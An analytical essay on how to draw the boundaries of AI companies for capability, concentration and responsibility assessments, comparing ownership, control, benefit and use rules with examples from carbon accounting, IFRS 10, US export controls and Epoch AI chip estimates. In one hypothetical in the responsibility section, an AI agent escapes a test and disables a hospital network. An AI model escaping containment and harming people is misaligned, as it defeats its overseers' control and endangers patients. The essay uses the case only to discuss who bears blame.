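# Defining the boundaries of an AI company for risk assessment

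## Why it matters what counts as part of an AI company

People who assess artificial intelligence companies ask how capable a company is, how large its share of the industry is, and whether it is responsible for some harm. To answer these questions, they first need an attribution rule, which defines the activities and resources that count as the company's own, including its chips, employees, subsidiaries and actions. Two careful analysts who use different attribution rules can reach very different figures for the same company.

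Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, rents most of its chips from cloud companies, including Amazon, which own data centres and sell the use of them. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon reserves a whole data-centre campus for training and running Anthropic's models. Amazon also owns 14.7% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, which covers Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon sells Claude to its own cloud customers, bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, and it also offers AI models that compete with Claude. Google, which owns 13.7% of Anthropic, does all of these things too, as Lichtenberg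 points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026).

A company register would list Anthropic and its cloud providers as separate companies, with separate shareholders and rival products. Yet 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to the share-sale filing cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In the same filing, Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that moving its work elsewhere would be slow and costly. An assessor who treats Anthropic as free-standing will miss that dependence, but merging it with Amazon would also need justifying. Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer at Anthropic, and Anthropic concedes that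 its providers' incentives may diverge from its own, as Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes.

### Legal persons, groups and chips

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, such as a human being or a corporation. When a corporation cannot pay its debts, its shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, so how much a creditor or an injured person recovers can depend on which legal person signed the contract or did the damage.

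A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, controls. The parent and all the companies it controls make up a corporate group. Affiliate is a wider term: two companies are affiliates if one controls the other, or if the same owner controls both. These definitions all depend on control, which is the power to decide what an organisation does. That power usually comes from votes, but it can also come from contracts or dependence. A company's share of the votes can differ from its financial stake. Asianet Newsable reports that at Anthropic, a company that holds the founders' special shares has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights, while a trust elects the majority of the board. Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the offer price, but it doesn't make Amazon a parent or an affiliate if control is judged by votes.

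Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the main examples of laboratories that are part of a larger company. They share their parent companies' chips with the systems that rank adverts and videos and, at Google, with cloud customers. The boundary of such a laboratory depends on internal budgeting, which outsiders can only estimate.

"Partner" is the loosest of these terms. In AI it can mean a reseller, a supplier, an investor or a joint developer of models, and readers can learn little from a press release about a partnership about who decides what. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's inputs, describes a case that is hard to classify in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). xAI, the developer owned by SpaceX, agreed to share its data centres with the coding company Cursor so that the two could develop models together, and SpaceX got an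 option to buy Cursor. Epoch AI places the deal somewhere between renting out chips and an acquisition. A contractor is easier to define. It is a person or firm that does work for a fee and remains a separate legal person.

AI developers also rely on computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips running in data centres. They use it for training, which sets a model's internal numbers by exposing it to data and feedback, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that newer models reliably do better on many tasks when they have more time to compute an answer, so a company's capacity to run models is part of what it can do.

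### One data centre, three purposes

Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, rents computing power from a fictional cloud company, Northgate. The world in this example has one million H100-equivalents, a unit for adding up different kinds of chips, equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Northgate owns 300,000 of them and Larch owns none. Northgate rents Larch a data centre with 100,000. It uses another 25,000 to run Larch's models for its own customers, and pays Larch a share of the revenue. It also holds 15% of Larch's shares, without voting rights.

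A capability assessment covers what a company can do now or soon with everything it can use, so the rented data centre counts as Larch's. Larch's engineers can start a training run there tomorrow, and renting the chips won't make the resulting model weaker. The lease terms can affect this judgement. If Northgate could take the building back at a month's notice, an assessor might count it for this month's training run but leave it out of a forecast for next year. The 25,000 hosted chips are different because Larch earns revenue from them but cannot decide to train on them.

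A concentration assessment measures how large a share of a resource, a market or a kind of power one actor commands. Here it is disputable whether the same building counts toward the share of Northgate, which owns it, or Larch, which uses it.

| Counting rule | Northgate's share | Larch's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips go to their owner | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Chips go to their user; hosted chips to Northgate | 20% | 10% | 30% |
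| Chips go to their user; hosted chips to Larch | 17.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Northgate by what it owns, Larch by what it rents | 30% | 10% | 40% |

Each rule that sums to 30% is defensible, and the choice between them depends on whether the concern is who could withhold chips or who is using them. The rule that sums to 40% is wrong because it counts the rented data centre twice. Where to count the hosted chips is also unsettled in real estimates. Epoch AI calls it "debatable" whether the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers are OpenAI's compute. OpenAI shares in the revenue but has no operational control. Including these chips might raise OpenAI's total by around a quarter.

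Double counting is a problem only when someone adds the figures from separate assessments, for example to present the sum as a share of the world total. An assessor of Northgate's capability may properly include both the hosted chips and Larch's model, because Northgate can run that model at will. An assessor of Larch may mention the same chips as a source of income.

Assessing responsibility means working out who could have prevented a harm and who must answer for it. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, escapes from a test in the rented data centre and disables a hospital's network. Larch trained the model and chose to run the test. A contractor set up the barrier that failed. Northgate runs the building's external network connections and might have cut them if its staff had seen the traffic in time. Larch's rental of the chips is relevant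 but doesn't determine how much blame each company bears, and Northgate's 15% shareholding is even less informative. An inquiry would have to find out who knew what and who could have stopped the agent. Responsibility may be divided differently if one of Northgate's customers uses Larch's model on the hosted chips to commit a crime, because Northgate holds the customer's account and can close it, whereas Larch may never have heard of the customer.

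The corporate group does not work as a single boundary for all of these purposes. It gives Larch a computing capacity of zero, which is an absurd starting point for assessing what Larch can do. Anyone who wanted a single boundary would still probably pick the corporate group, because registers and audited accounts record it, a company can tell in advance where it stands, and an analyst cannot stretch it to fit a conclusion.

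### Boundaries that are too narrow or too wide

An assessor who draws the boundary too narrowly will miss some of the company's power. This can happen by accident, as with Larch's zero, but a company can also bring it about deliberately. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want regulation to cover large developers rather than particular models, give the example of a statute that applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. If Larch spends $1.8 billion, it could set up two sister companies, give each half the budget, and keep both under the threshold.

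Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection against their own proposal and answer it with tools from other fields of law. Courts can "pierce the veil", disregarding a company's separate legal status and holding its owner liable. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law has an "integrated enterprise" test for treating nominally separate firms as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tools to work even better in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that a sham split would be obvious.

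That seems right for a company that divides itself up. It is less clear how the tools would apply to Larch and Northgate, which have no common parent and deal with each other for ordinary commercial reasons. If they developed a model together and each spent $900 million on it, neither would cross the spending threshold, and neither would be hiding anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan do allow for rules that cover "closely related groups of entities", but the difficulty is then deciding how closely related the entities must be.

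A narrow boundary can miss risks as well as money. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with such knowledge. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone. If the models were in separate subsidiaries and each subsidiary were assessed by itself, neither assessment would include that risk.

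Drawing the boundary too widely causes the opposite error, as the 40% in the table shows, and the error is easy to make with real companies. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so an analyst who credits Google DeepMind with everything Google owns and Anthropic with everything it rents counts some chips twice. Epoch AI avoids this by counting what each developer rents or uses and by assigning the laboratories inside Google and Meta only part of their parent companies' compute. On that basis, it finds that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

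A wide boundary also burdens firms that have no control over the spending attributed to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high spending threshold partly to spare start-ups, partly to avoid pushing the market towards a few large companies, and partly because regulators have limited time and expertise. If a rule credited every company with the spending of any investor that held a tenth of its shares, a start-up with twelve employees would cross the $1 billion threshold once Northgate held that stake. It would then have the same duties as a large company, despite having no say over Northgate's budget.

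Whether it is worse to draw the boundary too narrowly or too widely depends on what the assessment is for. If the aim is to foresee dangerous capabilities, overlooking a data centre is worse than including one too many. But when an assessment is used to assign duties or blame, too wide a boundary is at least as bad as too narrow a one, because it can hold a party responsible for something it could not have prevented.

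### Why firms have edges at all

Economists were studying the boundaries of firms long before AI companies existed. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. It tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase did not think this gave firms a sharp boundary, since the amount of direction can vary. He mentioned the weavers of Lancashire, who could rent both their power and their workroom.

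In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman began asking in 1983 why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Grossman and Hart (1986) answer in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that no contract can provide for everything, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then wants more, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print them. On this view, a firm consists of the assets it owns or controls. Buying the printing company would let the publisher make that decision, but the company's manager would lose control and so have less reason to put effort into the business.

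Larch leases Northgate's data centre. As long as the lease covers what Larch wants to do, ownership makes little practical difference. It matters when something comes up that the lease doesn't cover, such as an emergency shutdown or a request for another month of training when a rival customer wants the same chips. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, Northgate makes that decision because it owns the data centre. The theory has been challenged as an explanation of why firms exist, and VoxEU describes how an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to leave it out of nearly all his later work. It is still useful to an assessor as a reason to ask who decides matters that a contract doesn't mention.

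Coase also noticed that rules can change a firm's boundaries. A sales tax applies to exchanges between firms but not to the same exchanges within a firm, so it gives firms a reason to grow. A spending threshold for AI developers could have the opposite effect. If it counted only in-house research, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to buy the same research from outsiders.

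## Four tests: ownership, control, benefit and use

When Larch rents a data centre from Northgate, Northgate owns the building, Larch decides what runs in it, and both companies make money from it. An assessor who wants one figure for Larch must choose which of these relationships counts. Four attribution rules cover most of the choices. They are easiest to state for something with a definite size, such as a stock of chips.

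Under the ownership rule, a company counts a resource in proportion to its shares. If it owns a quarter of a firm with 100,000 chips, it counts 25,000. If it holds shares through another firm, it multiplies the percentages. Ownership is good evidence of who gains or loses when an asset changes in value, and outsiders can often look it up, but it is poor evidence of what a company can do. Under this rule, Larch has no chips, and an investor without votes counts part of a training run that it can neither start nor stop.

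Under the control rule, a company counts everything that belongs to the organisations it controls and nothing that belongs to anyone else. This rule suits the question of who could have ordered a change of plan, but it works badly where influence comes in degrees. A shareholder whose share of the votes rises from 49% to 51% may go from counting none of a firm to counting all of it, even though the same managers still run the firm in the same way.

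Under the benefit test, a company counts a resource in proportion to its share of the profit the resource earns. That share can differ from its shareholding, for example when a contract divides the revenue. Benefit is evidence of motive, since a company that takes a third of the profit from a model has a reason to keep the model on sale. But most such contracts are confidential, and a resource that loses money has no profit to divide. Many people and funds also profit from resources they have no say in.

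Under the use test, a company counts everything it can use for its own purposes during the assessment period, regardless of who owns it. This suits a capability assessment, but leases expire, so a figure for use means little without a date.

### A chain of two 60% holdings

Suppose a company called Top owns 60% of Middle, and Middle owns 60% of Bottom, which has 100,000 chips. Every share carries one vote, and a simple majority decides.

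The ownership rule gives Top 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of Bottom, or 36,000 chips. Middle's other shareholders have 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, and Bottom's other shareholders have the remaining 40%. Under the control rule, Top counts all 100,000 chips, because it can outvote Middle's other shareholders and choose Middle's directors, who cast 60% of the votes at Bottom.

The gap between ownership and control widens as the chain gets longer. With a third holding of 60%, Top's share falls to 21.6%. After four holdings of 51% in a row, Top owns less than 7% of the last company but has the same power to give it orders. The 36% figure is the right one for estimating how much of a loss at Bottom would fall on Top, while 100% is the right one for working out who could start a training run on Bottom's chips.

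### How carbon accounting handles it

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions have to decide whose emissions to include. Many use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules whose *Corporate Standard* offers three approaches to this decision.

Under the equity-share approach, a company counts emissions from an operation according to its share of the operation's economic risks and rewards. This share normally equals its percentage ownership, so the approach is usually an ownership test. When the two differ, the company uses its economic share, and the approach becomes a benefit test.

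Under the financial-control approach, a company counts all the emissions of an operation if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies to gain economic benefits. If partners share that power, each counts its equity share of the emissions. Under the operational-control approach, a company counts all the emissions if it has full authority to introduce and carry out its own operating policies at the site. The company with the operating licence usually has this authority, even though a big investment may still need the consent of all the partners.

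The standard includes an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries, whose holdings show how far the approaches can diverge.

| Operation | Holland's stake | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRW | 75%, through an 83% subsidiary | 62.25% | 100% | 100% |
| BGB | 50%, through the same subsidiary | 41.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Kahuna | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
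| QuickFix | 43% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Nallo | 56% | 56% | 0% | 0% |

IRW is the chain of two holdings described earlier. Holland's subsidiary shares financial control of BGB with a partner and therefore counts half of it. Holland controls the subsidiary, so it counts that entire half. Holland's operational figure for BGB is zero because the partner sets BGB's operating policies. The two cases to remember are QuickFix, which Holland controls with a minority of the shares, and Nallo, which it does not control despite holding a majority.

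The standard's guidance matches approaches to purposes and recommends no single approach for voluntary reports. Governments usually want figures based on operational control, because the operator has to comply. For estimating financial risk, equity share and financial control give a fuller picture, since a shareholder may have to pay for emissions at a plant it does not run. For judging managers, a control approach is fairer. At the time of the standard, BP reported by equity share and Royal Dutch/Shell by operational control, and WBCSD presents both as sound choices. The guidance also encourages companies to keep one set of figures by equity share and another by control.

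That counts against using a single boundary for every purpose, although the revised standard may offer fewer options. Slides from GHG Protocol (2025) for a February 2025 meeting show initial support in a working group for dropping equity share. In November, the options were still to keep all three approaches, drop some or require one, according to later slides from GHG Protocol (2025). The revision has since become part of a joint project with the standards body ISO. Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards* lists consultation on a full draft for the second quarter of 2027 and estimates publication in the fourth quarter of 2028.

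Rented property shows why the choice matters for AI. In March 2026, California's air regulator asked whether companies should report emissions by equity share or by control. National Law Review's *CARB Seeks Comment on Latest GHG Reporting Program Proposals Following Public Workshop* (2026) cites an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under operational control, a tenant with an ordinary operating lease typically reports emissions from the building or vehicle as part of its own operations. Under equity share, the tenant reports them in a separate category for emissions elsewhere in its supply chain. If Larch had to report emissions from its rented data centre, operational control would therefore work much like the use rule.

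### The accountants' definition of control

Financial accountants decide which companies belong in one set of group accounts. In the many countries that use international standards, they follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), or IFRS 10. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls another company only if the investor meets three conditions.

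- It has power, which means existing rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the company's returns.
- It stands to gain or lose as the company does better or worse. The standard's term for this is variable returns.
- It can use its power to change the amount of those returns.

An investor can have power without using it. A record of giving instructions is evidence of power, but it is not conclusive. A right that only protects its holder, such as a lender's right to step in after a default, does not amount to power. After a default, however, whether the lender has power may need to be reassessed, because the lender may then exercise the right.

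The third condition separates decision makers who act for themselves from those who act for others. A firm that runs a data centre for a fee may make every daily decision and still be the owner's agent. Pay is one clue to which role the firm has. *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, by the accounting firm Moore, explains that a decision maker is more likely to be acting for itself when its pay is large and variable compared with the returns expected from the business.

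Under IFRS 10, only one party can control a company, though any number may share its returns. If two investors must agree on every important decision, neither controls the company alone.

IFRS 10 therefore combines the control rule and the benefit rule, which makes it narrower than either. That is reasonable for group accounts, which show the finances of a parent and its subsidiaries as if they were one business. An assessor worried about dangerous models has less reason to require benefit as well as control, because someone who can order a reckless training run is just as dangerous without a financial stake in the company.

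### The US export rule that stops at 50%

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send these organisations many American goods. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not apply to a legally separate foreign company owned by a listed organisation unless BIS listed that company too. They did apply to a branch under another name, because a branch is not a separate legal person.

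BIS concluded that this gave listed organisations a reason to set up new companies, and it spent much of its time adding them to the list one by one. In response, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025), which exporters call the Affiliates Rule, would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

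BIS gives an example with four companies. A and B are on the list. A owns 35% of C and B owns 15%, so the restrictions cover C. C owns 50% of D, so they cover D as well, even though multiplying the holdings gives A and B together only 25% of D. If D owned half of a fifth company, the restrictions would cover that one too, although A and B's combined share would be only 12.5%. Because the 50% test starts afresh at each step, the rule works more like a control rule than its wording suggests.

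It is a rough version of one, though. C is covered even if A and B are rivals that never vote the same way and an unrelated owner of the other half could block them both. Conversely, National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that a firm is not automatically covered if a listed company owns 49% of it and runs it through the board, because the rule depends on ownership, not control. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for further checks. It can also list a firm by name when listed companies own less than 50% of it, or exempt one above that threshold.

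The main argument for a fixed percentage is that exporters can apply it. The Treasury already used 50% for its financial sanctions, so many exporters were familiar with the calculation. BIS conceded that exporters would still need more time and money, especially where ownership records are poor. An exporter is liable for a mistake even if it acted in good faith. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

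The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that when that date arrived, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without repealing or changing the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the delay to a trade truce in which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. BIS has left the public comments for later rulemaking. Unless it acts again, the restrictions will return when the suspension ends. Until then, the restrictions again do not cover a listed company's separate subsidiaries, for reasons unrelated to how those subsidiaries work.

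### One company under all four rules

Take another fictional developer, Sorrel, in a world with one million H100-equivalents.

- Sorrel owns 40,000 chips outright and runs its own models on them.
- It owns 60% of a subsidiary with 50,000 chips, appoints the board and can decide what the chips do. The subsidiary sells access to Sorrel's models and pays out its profit in proportion to shareholdings.
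- It rents 100,000 chips from Northgate.
- It owns another 20,000 chips and rents them to customers, who run their own software on them.
- Northgate uses 30,000 of its own chips to run Sorrel's models for Northgate's customers, and gives Sorrel 20% of the profit.

For rented chips, suppose that 40% of the profit goes to the owner and 60% to the tenant.

| Chips | Ownership | Control | Benefit | Use |
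|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel's own | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| In the 60% subsidiary | 30,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Rented from Northgate | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Rented out to customers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Northgate's, running Sorrel's models | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Total | 90,000 | 110,000 | 144,000 | 190,000 |
| Share of the world | 9% | 11% | 14.4% | 19% |

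Sorrel is more than twice as large under the use rule as under the ownership rule. Most of the difference comes from the chips it rents from Northgate, so a company that owned its data centres would show a much smaller gap.

The control column in the table counts the chips of organisations that Sorrel controls. If the test were control over the chips themselves, the total would include the 100,000 from Northgate and exclude the 20,000 with customers. That would make it 190,000, the same as under the use rule. An assessor who writes only that Sorrel "controls" a certain number of chips leaves out which of these tests was used, and the choice changes the total by 80,000.

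The benefit column is the least reliable because its figure of 60,000 depends on an assumed profit split that an outsider could seldom check. If the tenant kept 40% of the profit instead of 60%, the figure would fall to 40,000. Actual estimates of computing power mostly avoid this problem by counting chips that a company owns or uses.

### When the shares add up

Figures for several companies add up to the world total only if the fractions of each chip assigned to the companies add up to one. Whether they do depends on the rule and on how carefully people apply it.

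The ownership rule meets the condition if every count stops at the same level of the ownership chain. Otherwise, in the chain of 60% holdings, Bottom would count 100,000 chips, Middle 60,000 and Top 36,000, for a total of 196,000 when only 100,000 exist. Assessors can avoid this by counting chips only for the company with legal title to them, or by tracing every holding to the final shareholders. Many final shareholders are private individuals and pension funds, so with the second method the companies' counts will add up to less than the total number of chips.

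The control rule avoids double counting as long as each corporate group appears once, under its ultimate parent, but it can leave out jointly controlled assets. If two companies own a data centre equally and must agree on all major decisions, neither controls it alone, so neither company's total includes its chips. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's financial-control approach fills this gap by letting each partner in joint control count its equity share.

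Under the benefit rule, the companies' shares sum to the total if the assessor divides profit, but not if the assessor uses revenue. Suppose a customer pays Northgate $100 for access to Larch's model and Northgate passes $70 to Larch. If both book what they receive as revenue, their revenues total $170 on a sale of $100.

Under the use rule, the total across all companies depends on whether assessors count actual or possible use. The chips that companies actually used in a given hour add up to the world total minus idle chips. Possible use can add up to well over the world total. If three developers each have the right to use the same reserve of 10,000 chips, assessors may fairly add 10,000 to each developer's count, and the three together will seem to have 30,000.

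If partners in a business use different rules, they can double count its emissions or leave some unreported. Suppose Holland has a single partner in QuickFix, which owns the other 57%. If Holland reports by control and the partner by equity share, they report 157% of QuickFix's emissions. At Nallo, if a single partner owns the remaining 44%, the same choices would leave 56% of the emissions unreported. WBCSD says that double counting may not matter in voluntary reports if companies disclose their approach, but that trading schemes have to avoid it. Companies in such schemes buy and sell permits to emit, so counting a tonne twice distorts the number of permits they need.

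The same distinction explains why separate capability assessments can count the same chips, while a concentration assessment, which compares shares of one total, must count each chip only once. Even an assessor of Sorrel's capability should check that Sorrel has priority access to any chips it shares, and no one should assume that all the companies sharing them can run at full capacity at the same time.

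Carbon accountants report overlapping emissions in separate categories so that they aren't added together. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, scope 2 covers those from the electricity it buys and consumes, and scope 3 covers other indirect emissions. In one of the standard's examples, a power plant generates 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and emits 20 tonnes, which its owner reports in scope 1. A grid company loses 5 megawatt-hours in its wires and the final user consumes the other 95, so they report 1 tonne and 19 tonnes respectively in scope 2. Each scope totals 20 tonnes across the companies, but adding the two scopes together would count the same emissions twice and give 40. AI companies could similarly report the chips they own, rent and rent out in separate columns, so that readers could apply whichever rule suited their purpose.

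### Control without shares, and shares without control

Suppose Northgate builds a data centre for Larch and promises not to let anyone else use it. The whole building counts as part of Larch under the use rule, but none of it does under the ownership rule. On control, the committee that interprets IFRS 10 has considered a similar arrangement, in which a company exists only to lease one asset to one tenant. It concluded that the tenant's right to use the asset does not typically give the tenant power over the company. The company's returns depend on whether the rent arrives and on what the asset is worth when the lease ends, and the tenant does not manage either.

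The answer can change if the tenant has further rights, for example under a loan to the owner. The IFRS committee has also observed that one company can control another without having invested in it. The Australian version of the standard (AASB, 2011) describes companies in which votes settle only administrative matters and contracts govern everything important. An assessor who looked only at Larch's shareholdings would miss that kind of control, so the assessor should also check whether the contract gives Larch the right to set budgets, choose managers or decide what happens after the lease.

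A sole supplier is harder to classify. If only one firm makes the chips that Larch needs, that firm can halt Larch's work by refusing to sell. It has no right to tell Larch what to train, so it has no power over Larch under IFRS 10, which derives power from rights. The ownership and use rules do not assign it any of Larch's resources either. But a threat to stop deliveries may give it most of the influence that a board seat would, and none of the four rules records that influence well. Recording who could stop the company, and how quickly, is more informative than crediting the supplier with a percentage of Larch's chips.

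A foundation that appoints a developer's board may own no shares and receive no profit. It then scores zero for ownership, benefit and use, but the control rule attributes the whole company to it, assuming the board really decides what the company does. IFRS 10 may not treat the foundation as a parent, because its variable returns are unclear. Excluding the foundation would be a serious flaw in a responsibility assessment, since the people who choose the directors may be the only outsiders able to stop a dangerous project.

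Anthropic is more complicated because its trust and the company that holds the founders' special shares divide power over it. Under IFRS 10, when two investors can each direct different activities, the one that can direct the activities that most affect returns has power. Someone assessing danger could apply the same test to danger instead of returns, by finding out whether the trust or the shareholding company has more say over what Anthropic trains and releases.

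Shares without control are easier to deal with. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, so none of Anthropic's resources count as Amazon's under the control rule. Under the ownership rule, Amazon's share is 14.7% of any chips Anthropic owns outright.

Owning a majority of the shares may not give a group control. WBCSD describes oil and gas ventures in which a group owns more than half but cannot exert operational control, because a minority partner has a veto on the board. The minority partner cannot run the venture alone either, but it can veto a reckless proposal. If it failed to do so and an accident resulted, investigators would want to know why.

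## Computing power that is owned, rented or hosted by others

The examples of Larch and Sorrel used exact chip counts. Real developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so analysts have to estimate the counts from power figures, financial accounts and satellite images. Epoch AI's estimates, which follow a version of the use rule, are among the most detailed available to the public. Epoch AI published estimates for the end of 2025 in May 2026 and revised them that September.

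### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In May, Epoch AI converted the end-of-2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the three steps of the method in full.

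The first step is to decide what the gigawatts measure. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI most likely meant the power that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, the true figure would be up to about 30% lower than the May estimate. The second step is to divide the power among types of chip, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The third step is to convert each type into H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speeds in 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI.

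The computing power that 1.9 gigawatts can run depends heavily on the mix of chips. On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and the network. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and about 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. OpenAI had some of each generation, and the September estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

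A second method estimates the number of chips from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates its rate of spending by December and divides that by the hourly price of a rented chip, which gives 1.64 million chips. This is reassuringly close to the estimate from power, although the two methods differ by about 30% for the end of 2024 (384,000 from power, 506,000 from spending).

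To turn the count into a share, Epoch AI also needs a world total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, but only about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's share is about 11% in the first case and 14% in the second, and Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 15%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for between 20% and 30%. There is little evidence on installation time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year.

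The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI treats this figure as a rival's possibly biased guess and widens its uncertainty range accordingly. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which may mean that Anthropic's capacity grew late in the year or that its chips were cheaper. Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, provides some physical evidence. It held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented more elsewhere. Epoch AI's September estimate for the company is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

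### The laboratories inside Google and Meta

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 4.98 million H100-equivalents according to the September figures. Google DeepMind had far less, and Epoch AI's central estimates show how Google allocated the rest.

About 3.42 million of the chips, measured in H100-equivalents, were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

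0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying this to the chips that were running gives about 1.58 million. Of the 3.4 million excluded, nearly 1.6 million were not yet in operation, about 1.1 million were used for other cloud work, and about 0.7 million ran Google's other products, including its advertising systems.

The 35% and 57% figures are the weak points in this estimate. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, which suggests that DeepMind did about as much research as OpenAI. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing power. That is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud, because only a tenth would remain for search, adverts and the consumer version of Gemini. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind is 1.01 million to 2.55 million,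 so DeepMind may have had no more computing power than OpenAI, even though Google owned almost three times what OpenAI used.

Meta poses the same problem. It owned about 2.31 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.72 million were running, but many of them powered the recommender systems that choose posts and adverts on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are also large neural networks, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI attributes about half of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of roughly a third to four-fifths, and adds a small allowance for rented chips to reach a total of 996,000 H100-equivalents. It calls the estimate "vibe-sy" and bases the split partly on remarks that analysts made on a podcast.

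Even a perfect measure of the computing power an AI laboratory uses now would omit what its parent company could reassign to it. Google can move chips from adverts to DeepMind without outside approval, and Meta shifted its priorities towards its laboratory in late 2025. To forecast what DeepMind could do within a year, an assessor might count all of Google's running chips except the 1.1 million serving other cloud work. That leaves about 2.3 million, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million. The 2.3 million is an upper limit, since Google would have to shut down systems that earn most of its money to reach it, but OpenAI has no comparable reserve.

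### Five developers by ownership and use

The table compares computing power used and computing power owned, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of December 2025. The usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the ownership figures come from its documentation.

| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent | Rank | Used by the developer | Rank |
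|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 1 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 2 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 0.55 (0.55–0.71) | 3 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 5 |
| OpenAI | very little | joint last | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1 |
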